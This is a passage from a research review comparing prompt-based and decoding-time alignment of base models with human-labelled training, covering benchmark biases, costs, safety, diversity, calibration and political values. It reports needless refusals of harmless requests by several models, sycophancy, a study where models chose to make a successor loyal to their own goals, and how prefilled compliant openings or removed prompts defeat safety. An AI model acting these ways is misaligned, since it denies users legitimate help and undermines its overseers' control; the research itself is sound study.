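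A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points is small compared with these shifts, so neither ranking deserves much weight. Human raters also saw little difference. Lin and colleagues asked people to compare answers to 100 of the instructions. For Llama-2-70B, the raters called 75.1% of the pairs ties, preferred URIAL in 16.5% and preferred the chat model in 8.4%. If the comparisons are independent, two equally good models would produce a lead that large about one time in ten.

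The comparison also depends on the prompts. When Singla and colleagues gave the URIAL prompt to the tuned models as well, the tuned models beat the base models by about 0.2 points in both families. Someone who already has a tuned model would therefore gain nothing in average quality by switching to the base model. The much larger gaps on MT-Bench, such as the 2.5 points between GPT-4-Base with URIAL and the tuned GPT-4, are less likely to disappear if the judge changes.

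### How length and style affect the scores

LLM judges tend to rate longer answers higher. They also give higher ratings for politeness, headings and numbered lists, and may do the same for text that resembles their own. Style can outweigh correctness, as in Raghavendra and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

Length alone doesn't explain URIAL's scores. In Lin and colleagues' test, Llama-2-70B's answers with URIAL averaged 171 words and scored higher than the chat version's, which averaged 258. Llama-2-7B's answers also scored higher with three plain examples, where they averaged 87 words, than with a bare template, where they averaged 162. For Mistral-7B, however, URIAL's answers were both longer and better rated than the tuned model's, so length may have helped there.

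AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for length by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form, the chance that model A beats model B on an instruction is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(q + t + b\,\ell)$$

Here $q$ is A's general advantage, $t$ adjusts for the instruction, $\ell$ is a rescaled difference in length and $b$ is the judge's preference for longer answers. After the fit, the software sets $\ell$ to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a total of 0.41 inside the brackets. If A's longer answers contribute 0.60 to that total, removing their contribution leaves −0.19, which corresponds to a win rate of 45%.

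This correction is useful, but it adjusts only for length, not for features such as a warm greeting or a tidy list. The regression also treats padding and useful detail alike, so a method that makes answers more complete may lose some of the credit it deserves.

Developers can also tune a prompt to one test without noticing. Zhao and colleagues tried adding each of 100 candidate examples to URIAL and kept the one that gave the best MT-Bench score. For Mistral-7B v0.2, the chosen example raised the first-answer score from 7.00 to 7.52. But the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which was not used to choose the example, fell from 8.2% to 7.5%, so at least some of Mistral's gain was specific to MT-Bench. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure improved both scores.

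DRPO has a similar problem, because one version of GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the prompts and another scored the results. There is some evidence that the scores still track human opinion, since Lin and colleagues report that people agreed with GPT-based judgements in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons. But those comparisons covered ordinary instructions and answers of similar quality, so they provide little evidence about whether a judge would notice a wrong calculation in a well-presented answer.

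### What the tests leave out

Of the 1,000 instructions in just-eval-instruct, 420 come from AlpacaEval, 300 from LIMA, 80 from MT-Bench and 200 from two safety collections. Nearly all are single questions with single answers, and MT-Bench adds only one follow-up. Developers train late-2026 models for long conversations, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, and work that lasts hours. The tests in the opening table barely cover these uses. SIGMA's tests included simulated agents, but only for a model that was already an assistant.

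A demonstration by Lin and colleagues shows what can go wrong even in a short conversation. A user asks Llama-2-7B with URIAL for a Bloody Mary recipe, then for ways to make it special, and later for a name for the new drink. The model opens three of its four replies with "Hello!", as the examples in the prompt do. Its list of ten names includes "The Bloody Mary" and six variations such as "The Bloody Mary Deluxe". Lin and colleagues present the exchange as a success, and staying on topic for four turns is a success for a base model. But the model also copies the form of a first reply, with a greeting and a numbered list, where the conversation called for something else.

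Small differences in reliability matter more in long tasks. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and any bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 82% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 13%. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single answers. The real gap may be smaller because agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but similar scores on single questions are poor evidence that two models will perform similarly on long tasks.

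### The break-even point

Labelled training costs a lot once and then nothing extra per answer. Most lightweight methods cost little at the start and a bit more for every answer. If labelled training has a fixed cost $F$ and the lightweight method adds $c$ to the cost of each answer, the lightweight method is cheaper until the number of answers reaches

$$n^* = \frac{F}{c}$$

If the lightweight method has a set-up cost $L$, the numerator becomes $F - L$. For DRPO, $L$ is small. Optimising the system prompt takes about 260 calls and improving the examples takes another 176, for a total of about $22, assuming five cents per call. The search may not need repeating for each model. Llama-2-70B scored 4.19 with the system prompt that Singla and colleagues had optimised for Mistral-7B, compared with 4.23 with its own prompt.

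Human-written labels account for most of $F$. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that each one costs $1.30. At that price, the 1,418,091 comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost about $1.84 million, and the 5,000 human labels in the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment would cost $6,500. A model's labels cost about one cent each, so labelling the Llama 2 comparisons with a model would cost about $14,200. These figures are illustrations rather than what the companies paid, and they exclude the cost of human-written answers.

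The computation for training on such labels can be much cheaper than the labels. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. If each comparison contains 1,000 tokens, one pass through Meta's comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 410 hours, which would cost roughly $1,200 at an assumed $3 an hour. Complete recipes cost far more because they also include instruction tuning, sampling during reinforcement learning, failed runs and salaries. At the same assumed price, the 512 GPUs that Amazon used for Rufus-Air's instruction tuning would cost about $37,000 a day.

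For the cost of each answer, the example below relies on these assumptions:

- An answer has 250 tokens, about the average length of Llama-2-70B's answers with URIAL.
- Generating a million tokens costs $1, so an ordinary answer costs $0.00025.
- Reusing a stored prefix costs $0.05 per million tokens, a tenth of the assumed price for processing new input.
- $F$ includes only the preference labels, and both approaches give equally good answers.

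URIAL's 1,011-token prefix then adds about $0.00005 to each answer. RAIN makes generation take roughly four times as long, so it adds about three times the ordinary cost, or $0.00075.

| Fixed cost of the labels | Break-even with a stored 1,011-token prefix | Break-even with a fourfold slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| $1.84 million (1.42 million human labels) | 36 billion answers | 2.5 billion answers |
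| $14,200 (the same number of model labels) | 280 million answers | 19 million answers |
| $6,500 (5,000 human labels) | 130 million answers | 8.7 million answers |

A service that gives a million answers a day would take nearly seven years to reach 2.5 billion answers, but 19 days to reach 19 million. The price of labels therefore matters as much as the speed of the method. Cheap model-generated labels have weakened the financial case for slow search methods such as RAIN, but a short stored prompt stays cheap at almost any scale.

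The break-even point for URIAL's prompt depends on storing the prefix. Processing it afresh each time, at the assumed $0.50 per million tokens for new input, would cost ten times as much and lower the break-even point by the same factor. Han's method uses about 3,000 tokens of new examples for each question, which adds $0.0015 per answer at these prices, twice what the fourfold slowdown adds. For someone who runs Llama-2-70B directly, stored tokens may cost less than the assumed price, because attending to 1,011 extra tokens adds only about 2% to the arithmetic for each new token, although the stored activations also take up memory.

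By a similar estimate based on model sizes, running two 7-billion-parameter models beside a 70-billion-parameter one for proxy-tuning adds about 20% to the computation, or $0.00005 per answer. The same two models more than double the computation of a 13-billion-parameter model, so the method makes most sense when the guiding models are much smaller than the model they guide.

Even past the break-even point, a developer may not need to buy human labels. Li and colleagues suggest using RAIN to write training data and then fine-tuning the model on it, which would replace the cost per answer with a fixed cost. At the prices above, 100,000 RAIN answers would cost about $100 to generate. They left this for future work, so they did not measure how much of the benefit the fine-tuned model would keep. Context distillation similarly stores the effect of a prompt in the model's weights, and the evidence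 for it is better. It makes sense to start with a prompt and store its effect in the weights only if the volume of use justifies it.

Combining steering with DPO can also save labels. In the AlignEZ experiment on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 preference pairs, DPO on 1% of the pairs plus steering matched DPO on 25%. That saves about 14,700 labels, worth some $19,000 at the human price. But GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, and at one cent each the saving is about $150. The saving would matter mainly where only people can supply the labels, for example because the judgements need medical training.

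### Access to models and hardware

A method's cost matters only if people have the model access it requires. Prompting needs only a text interface, but the model's owner must offer the base version, which companies with closed models rarely do. RAIN also needs to return to an earlier point in an answer and continue from there. For proxy-tuning, Liu and colleagues point out that companies often publish the vocabulary even when they keep the model private, so outsiders could still match small open models to that vocabulary. Steering and training need deeper access, although some companies offer fine-tuning as a service.

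Training also needs far more memory. Li and colleagues note that RLHF with PPO uses four models or parts of models: the model being trained, the frozen reference, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. RAIN needs about as much memory as ordinary generation. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. Standard full training needs around 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and the optimiser's running averages, or more than a terabyte for a model of that size, before counting the other three models. Methods such as LoRA greatly reduce this, but Lin and colleagues wrote that the cost of tuning kept ordinary laboratories from aligning models with more than 30 billion parameters.

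They also describe a case in which lightweight alignment is clearly the better choice. During pre-training, developers save copies of the unfinished model and want to know how good an assistant each one could become. Training every copy on labelled data would be wasteful, because each has to answer relatively few test questions. With 100 copies and 1,000 questions each, URIAL's prefix would add about $5 to the cost of generating the answers.

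### Many groups with different needs

If $G$ groups of users want different behaviour from the same model and each needs its own labels, the fixed cost rises to $G \times F$, but each group accounts for only a fraction of the answers. Suppose a clinic, a school and a law firm each want a different manner, and each generates 10,000 answers a month. With 5,000 human labels per group, even a method that runs four times slower would take 72 years to cost more than human-labelled training. If a model supplied the labels, $F$ would fall to $50 per group. The slow method would then lose its cost advantage after about seven months, and the stored prompt after about eight years.

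Adila and colleagues propose steering for this situation. One set of weights can serve every group, and the software changes only the directions or their strength. But qualities whose directions overlap, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, are hard to adjust separately. Prompts are more flexible, since a few sentences can describe almost any policy. Training can also serve many groups from one model, with a small LoRA addition for each.

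Lightweight methods don't reduce the cost of checking the result, which every group still has to do. A test with 500 human comparisons costs $650 at $1.30 each and can detect a win rate that differs from 50% by about 4.4 percentage points. Testing for 100 groups would cost $65,000, far more than writing the prompts is likely to cost. Using an LLM judge would reduce the total to about $500, but its length and style biases would affect the results for all 100 groups.

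## How do the two approaches differ in safety and side effects?

The cost estimates assumed that both approaches give equally good answers in ordinary use. Even then, the resulting assistants can differ in how easily someone can remove their alignment and in what else changed when developers aligned them.

### What remains when nobody applies the method

A prompt, a decoding rule or an activation edit works only while the operator applies it, so anyone who holds the weights can leave it out and run the plain base model. Training on human labels changes the weights, so everyone who downloads the tuned model gets the trained behaviour by default. Context distillation and training on self-made labels also change the weights, so their effects persist in the same way without human labels.

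The difference matters little when people can use a model only through a company's service, because they can't delete the company's prompt. They can still try to word requests so that the model ignores it. The difference matters much more when the model's weights are published.

Changes to the weights aren't permanent either. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) averaged the weights of base models with those of their tuned versions to repair a side effect of tuning, but toxicity rose as the mixture moved towards the base model. The averaging requires no training or graphics processor.

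Later training can also weaken safety, even when its purpose is harmless. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) theorize that the damage depends on how similar the data is, how much the contexts overlap and the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Lightweight methods may not repair this damage, since in the *AlignBeam* tests RAIN and Nudging both failed on models weakened this way.

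### Safety in the first few words

Safety training often mainly changes the start of an answer, where Lin and colleagues found the largest differences between base and aligned models. In Lin and Zhang's tests, 54% of attacks on the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded when the response already contained the start of a compliant answer.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can happen. Suppose a base model begins to comply with a harmful request 60% of the time and, once it has begun, finishes the answer 95% of the time. It then gives the harmful answer in 57% of cases. If training cuts the first figure to 1% and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to about 1%. But once an answer has a compliant opening, the tuned model still finishes it 95% of the time, as the base model does.

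A prompt probably has the same weakness, since Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL's effect on token probabilities fades after the first few tokens. They measured this on ordinary answers, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

Checking the text during generation deals with the problem more directly. The base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B were about equally safe when Phan and colleagues' repeated check was running. Without the check, the tuned model was only somewhat safer than the base model, so labelled training had not done much against those particular requests.

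### Prompted base models against tuned models

The 200 harmful or provocative requests in just-eval-instruct allow a direct comparison. The table gives the average safety scores that Lin and colleagues reported, on a scale from 1 to 5. A dash means they reported no result.

| Base model | Bare template | URIAL, 3 examples | URIAL, 8 examples | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.57 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 (RLHF), 4.60 (instruction tuning only) |
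| Mistral-7B | – | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 (instruction tuning only) |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.50 | 4.96 | – | 5.00 (RLHF) |

The two RLHF models have perfect safety scores. The models with only instruction tuning score lower than URIAL with its longer prompt, and Mistral's model also scores lower than URIAL with the shorter one. A good prompt can therefore be safer than instruction tuning alone, but in this test it didn't quite match Meta's RLHF, which used a large collection of safety comparisons.

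Small differences near the top of the scale can matter. An average of 4.96 over 200 answers could mean eight answers with a score of 4, or two with a score of 1. An average of 4.29 could include up to 35 answers with the lowest score. If two answers in 200 are really unsafe, a service that receives 10,000 such requests a day would give 100 unsafe answers daily.

The test also used mostly plain requests, and disguised ones may widen the gap between prompting and training. In the *PolicyAlign* experiment, disguised requests were the main reason a safety policy worked better when trained into the weights than when given in the prompt. The model in that experiment was already instruction-tuned, so a base model might do worse with the same prompt.

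### Loss of variety

Tuned models tend to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured this at each stage of training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, on 15 tasks, and computed the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt.

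The versions are trained from one base model in three ways. "Think" learns to reason at length by training on answers that two other models wrote. "Instruct" starts from Think's instruction-tuned version and trains on data from more sources. "RL-Zero" skips instruction tuning and DPO and goes straight to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

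| Route | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On average, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks did little harm to variety, but it can greatly reduce variety on a single task. On GSM8K, it removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct, probably because the reward favours one dominant way of solving the problems.

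Human labels aren't the main cause here either, since models wrote the training answers and supplied the preferences. Imitating a narrow set of sources seems to be enough to reduce variety. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which were worth losing. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of Python problems and 83% on instructions with checkable rules.

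In creative writing, the base model's 16 stories amounted to 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for Think and Instruct, but an LLM judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half its comparisons with the base model, so it had not learned to write better stories.

### What human preferences add

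Human preference labels bring a separate pressure towards conventional answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a collection of human ratings, choosing pairs that the raters had marked as equally correct. The raters still tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that a base model found more probable. To measure the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* writes the reward as

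$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and estimates $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Among equally good answers, the bias has the same effect as power sampling. Suppose a base model produces one joke 40% of the time and three others 20% of the time each, and all four are equally funny. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the exponent is 3, and the most common joke's share rises to 73%. The estimates of $\alpha$ use the average log-probability per token, so they don't directly give the exponent for a whole answer.

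*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead attributes the loss of variety to the KL term in preference training. The formula allows both causes, because the exponent depends on $\beta$ as well as $\alpha$.

Games clearly show the effect of losing randomness. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had Llama 3.1 models play hide and seek against a program that could read their probabilities and always searched the most likely place. Perfectly random play would score 71.4 (wins minus losses), and the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51.0. They also tested Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI trained with public data. It scored 6.2 after instruction tuning, −30.2 after DPO and −33.6 after a final stage of reinforcement learning, so nearly all the decline came before that last stage.

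In a small poetry contest, human judges chose the base model's poem as the most original on all four topics and never as the most pleasant. They preferred it overall on only one topic. Originality had almost no correlation with overall preference, so training on such preferences does little to reward originality.

How much tuning reduces the variety of a model's answers depends on the training recipe. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA. All ten were grouped as having the same meaning for 28.5% of questions with the tuned Qwen3 14B, 1.0% with its base version, and 0.5% with Tülu 3. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can also be too varied for a task, and that instruction tuning can correct either too little or too much variety.

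Researchers have shown that base models are more varied, but it is only an assumption that they stay that way after light alignment. West and Potts used plain prompts, without URIAL or steering. Power sampling is designed to narrow the choice of answers, and URIAL's repeated "Hello!" suggests that a fixed prompt can narrow their form.

There is better evidence that a prompt can restore variety to a tuned model. The method in *Verbalized Sampling* asks for several answers with their probabilities, and it recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. People rated the variety of its jokes at 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.83 for jokes requested one at a time. Asking for a list of jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so the probabilities added little for jokes, but they made more difference for poems and stories.

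### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. Expected calibration error measures departures from this. The software sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\, \big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ answers fall in group $m$. Hu and colleagues compared seven base models with their tuned versions on MMLU-Pro.

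| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, tuned (%) | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2 | 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

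Calibration got much worse in every pair. The tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma was overconfident, with an average confidence of about 96% even though it got fewer than half the questions right. The tuned models had been through their developers' whole post-training, so the figures can't separate the effect of human preferences from that of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

Loss of variety makes overconfidence harder to detect. A common check is to sample several answers and see whether they agree. Liu points out that when all ten sampled answers mean the same thing, their agreement doesn't help tell whether they are right. On those questions, the model's token probabilities still helped a little. They showed more uncertainty for a wrong answer than for a right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

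Averaging the weights of the base and tuned models can repair some of the damage from tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues tested a mixture weighted 70% towards the tuned model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The mixture got 33.0% right, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. But averaging also raises toxicity, so a developer would have to test each mixture for safety.

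A prompted base model probably keeps much of its calibration because its weights are unchanged, but Hu and colleagues didn't test one. Nudging offers some indirect support, since it works well only if help is useful where the base model's probabilities are low.

### The alignment tax and lost knowledge

Researchers call the ability that a model loses through alignment the alignment tax. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives it a geometric definition. The theory treats safety and an ability as directions in a model's activations, separated by an angle $\theta$, and treats training as a shift of limited length $B$. If the ability changes by $\Delta_C$, the largest possible gain in safety is

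$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\theta + \sin\theta\, \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

At 90 degrees, training can raise safety by the full $B$ without affecting the ability. At 120 degrees, the same gain lowers the ability by $B/2$, and keeping the ability unchanged limits the safety gain to $0.87B$. At 60 degrees, the full safety gain raises the ability by $B/2$. Young defines the tax rate for one ability as $\cos^2\theta$, which is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, so the rate measures how strongly safety and the ability are linked, but not whether improving safety raises or lowers the ability.

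Hu and colleagues found that tuning caused little loss of knowledge. Accuracy rose in three models and fell in four, and the average change was close to zero. The largest fall was 2.6 points, in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Averaging the tuned Gemma's weights with the base model's raised accuracy by more than 4 points, to above the base model's score, so tuning had not simply erased the base model's knowledge.

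Models can still get individual facts wrong. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that it had become Meta, while the instruction-tuned version said that the name had not changed. This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

Safety training can also reduce a model's general ability. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning for safety often makes models forget general skills. Its method removes the part of each safety update that would disturb those skills. Young reports that it lowers performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks, with mathematics and coding as exceptions. Alignment can also affect values other than the one targeted. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) tested four models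 on 29,568 samples and found that interventions with similar gains on one value could change the others in very different ways.

Lightweight methods leave the model's weights frozen, so they can't erase knowledge stored there. They can still make the model less accurate while they are in use, as the side effects of steering show. Proxy-tuning has the best evidence of a real advantage. It beat the tuned model on written TruthfulQA answers, although it did much worse in mathematics.

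### Habits that nobody meant to teach

Developers assemble post-training data from many collections, each with its own purpose. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3 to accidental patterns in this mixture. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding collection. The model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code nobody asked for.

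Such habits can lower test scores. Murray and colleagues reworded 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then wrote 70% fewer tokens, often answering with a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The rewording barely affected a Qwen2 model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a similar case, in which Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

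#### Agreement and contradiction

If people prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model fitted to their choices will reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. One of Tülu 3's collections contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to disagree. Around 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, and the model learned to reject true claims in the same form. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked for the date.

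To test the cause, Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different amounts of this data. Removing the false-invention questions reduced the error, and so did adding questions about true inventions. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The error therefore came from an imbalance in the examples, which developers can fix once they know about it. Because the experiment measured a side effect of reducing sycophancy, it doesn't show how much sycophancy human labels cause.

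Removing human labels does not guarantee that a model will avoid deference. In Canavan and colleagues' experiments, an opinion attributed to a professor misled most of the unsupervised methods. A base model's training data includes plenty of text in which people defer to experts. The claim that a prompted base model would be less sycophantic than a tuned one is still only an assumption.

#### Refusing harmless requests

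Murray and colleagues also built a program that searches for prompts that set off a given fault. One was an ordinary programming request that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused, apparently because the names in the code included "invoice" and "voucher". In the search for needless refusals, all 75 of the final prompts worked against Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, compared with 13% of them against Gemini 3 and 1% against Claude Opus 4.5. Users would not meet failures at these rates, because the program looks for them. But when the team rephrased prompts from its searches 20 times each, the average failure rate was typically still in the tens of percent, so the failures didn't depend only on exact wording.

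Lightweight methods have a mixed record on needless refusals. Lin and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, and they credit URIAL with a more flexible balance. However, URIAL made an OLMo base model refuse harmless questions, and *PolicyAlign* made needless refusals somewhat more common. Guidance from a reward model reduced such refusals in Lin and Zhang's tests, and choosing the best of 64 answers nearly eliminated them. Both lightweight methods and human-labelled training can teach a model to react to alarming words instead of the request.

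A prompt makes accidental habits easier to find. Someone can read all 1,011 tokens of URIAL in a few minutes and see why the model keeps saying "Hello!". Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data has about 940,000 examples, so correcting a habit means finding the examples that cause it and training again. Murray and colleagues found that a system prompt can suppress some of these habits in the meantime, but only while the operator keeps it in place.

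## Whose values does a model express when nobody labels its answers?

A model can only be aligned to somebody's standard. In labelled training, the standard comes from thousands of judgements about particular answers. In lightweight methods, it comes from a page of example conversations, a list of principles or even one word in a question, and often only a few researchers choose that text.

### One question, five ways to change the answer

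Suppose a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal, a question on which thoughtful people disagree. The table gives hypothetical examples of how a choice within each method could change the model's response.

| Method | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Example answers that give direct advice lead to a recommendation | Example answers that list points on each side lead to an overview |
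| Self-evaluation | Asking whether a draft is "harmful" counts against supporting legalisation, because the draft approves of ending a life | Asking whether a draft ignores patients' wishes counts against opposing it |
| Activation steering | Describing the helpful agent as compassionate favours a personal, sympathetic answer | Describing it as careful favours a warning about abuse |
| Written principles | "Respect personal freedom" favours legalisation | "Protect vulnerable people" favours restrictions |
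| Guidance from an aligned model | A model tuned on neutral answers passes on neutrality | A model tuned on agreeable answers passes on support |

The actual prompts leave much unspecified. The URIAL prompt tells the assistant that it "can reject to answer some controversial topics", but Lin and colleagues don't list the topics, and none of their three examples is a political question. The base model has to infer which topics count from how people use the word "controversial". Li and colleagues acknowledge that human goals and preferences enter RAIN through the wording of its self-evaluation question. AlignEZ, from Adila and colleagues, leaves even more to the base model, which writes its own description of a helpful agent.

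An aligned model used as a guide carries the values in its own training data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how instruction tuning changes a model's stance on 550 questions about issues such as immigration and abortion. Of the relevant examples they sampled, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat, a public dataset of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and 67% were supportive in Alpaca, a public dataset of machine-written tasks. Training on WildChat made a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration. Training it on Alpaca instead barely changed its neutrality but raised its support by 15 points. Both datasets are meant to teach general instruction following, so a developer can change a model's politics without intending to.

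### What the base model supplies

A request for a "fair" or "harmless" answer works because the base model has learned how people use these words. That saves a great deal of labelling, but the meanings come from whoever wrote the training text.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open model families. About 5% of the pre-training documents had a clear political leaning. Among these, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data, the ratio was about 6.3 to 1.

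The team also compared the stances in each dataset with those of the model trained on it, across eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88, and the Olmo 3 base model already reached about 0.9. This is weak evidence that the training data caused the models' stances, because eight issues is a small sample and the pre-training datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. A model would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own. The result does suggest that an untuned model isn't politically neutral.

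### Whose opinions the models reflect

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 opinion-poll questions. For a question with $N$ ordered answers, the score is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total shift needed to turn the model's spread of answers into the group's. Moving 10% of the answers by two places counts as 0.2. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table shows average scores for one of OpenAI's base models and one that it trained with human feedback.

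| Group | Base model (davinci) | Tuned model (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model's answers are closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes, and the tuned model's are closest to those of liberals and people with high incomes. But the tuned model is further than the base model from every group in the table. It typically puts more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while real groups are divided.

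The score favours models that spread their answers across the options. If people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four answers, a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67, while one that answers at random scores 0.83. Some of the base model's advantage may therefore come from giving more varied answers. OpenAI had also not fully described its models, so the base and tuned versions may differ in more than tuning. A tuned model from AI21 Labs stayed close to the base models, which suggests that human feedback doesn't always cause this shift.

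Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested matched pairs of base and tuned models in *Emulate or Estimate?*, with random answering as a baseline. They asked 59 economic questions from a 2019 survey in two ways. In the first, the model answered repeatedly as a member of the public, and an LLM judge sorted its free-text replies into the survey's categories. In the second, the model predicted what share of people chose each answer. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real results, so lower is better.

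| Model | Answering as a person: base | Answering as a person: tuned | Predicting the shares: base | Predicting the shares: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Random answering scores 0.582. The base models clearly beat this when answering as people, so indecision doesn't explain all of their advantage. But on a stricter measure that gives no credit for near misses, they beat random answering in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The tuned models generally contain more information about what people think but reproduce the range of views less well.

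Tuning can bring a model closer to some populations. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reviews studies that found a tilt towards Western values and left-leaning opinions. However, *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that post-training brought OLMo 2 closer to respondents in one international survey, though it moved the model's unadjusted answers further from people's in two others.

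### Changing what a model reads about AI

Prompts such as URIAL ask a base model to write as an AI assistant, so its behaviour may also depend on what its training text says about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI. The base models then chose between two actions in scenarios such as designing a successor, where the misaligned choice was to make the successor loyal to the model's own goals.

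| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added text | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

After identical instruction tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on extra text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The added text lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four points. The test of misaligned choices was simple, since the models only picked one of two written options and much of the added text described AI systems making the right choice in similar scenarios. People's judgement still mattered, because the researchers chose the safety texts that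 Claude Opus 4.5 used to write the scenarios and the aligned choices.

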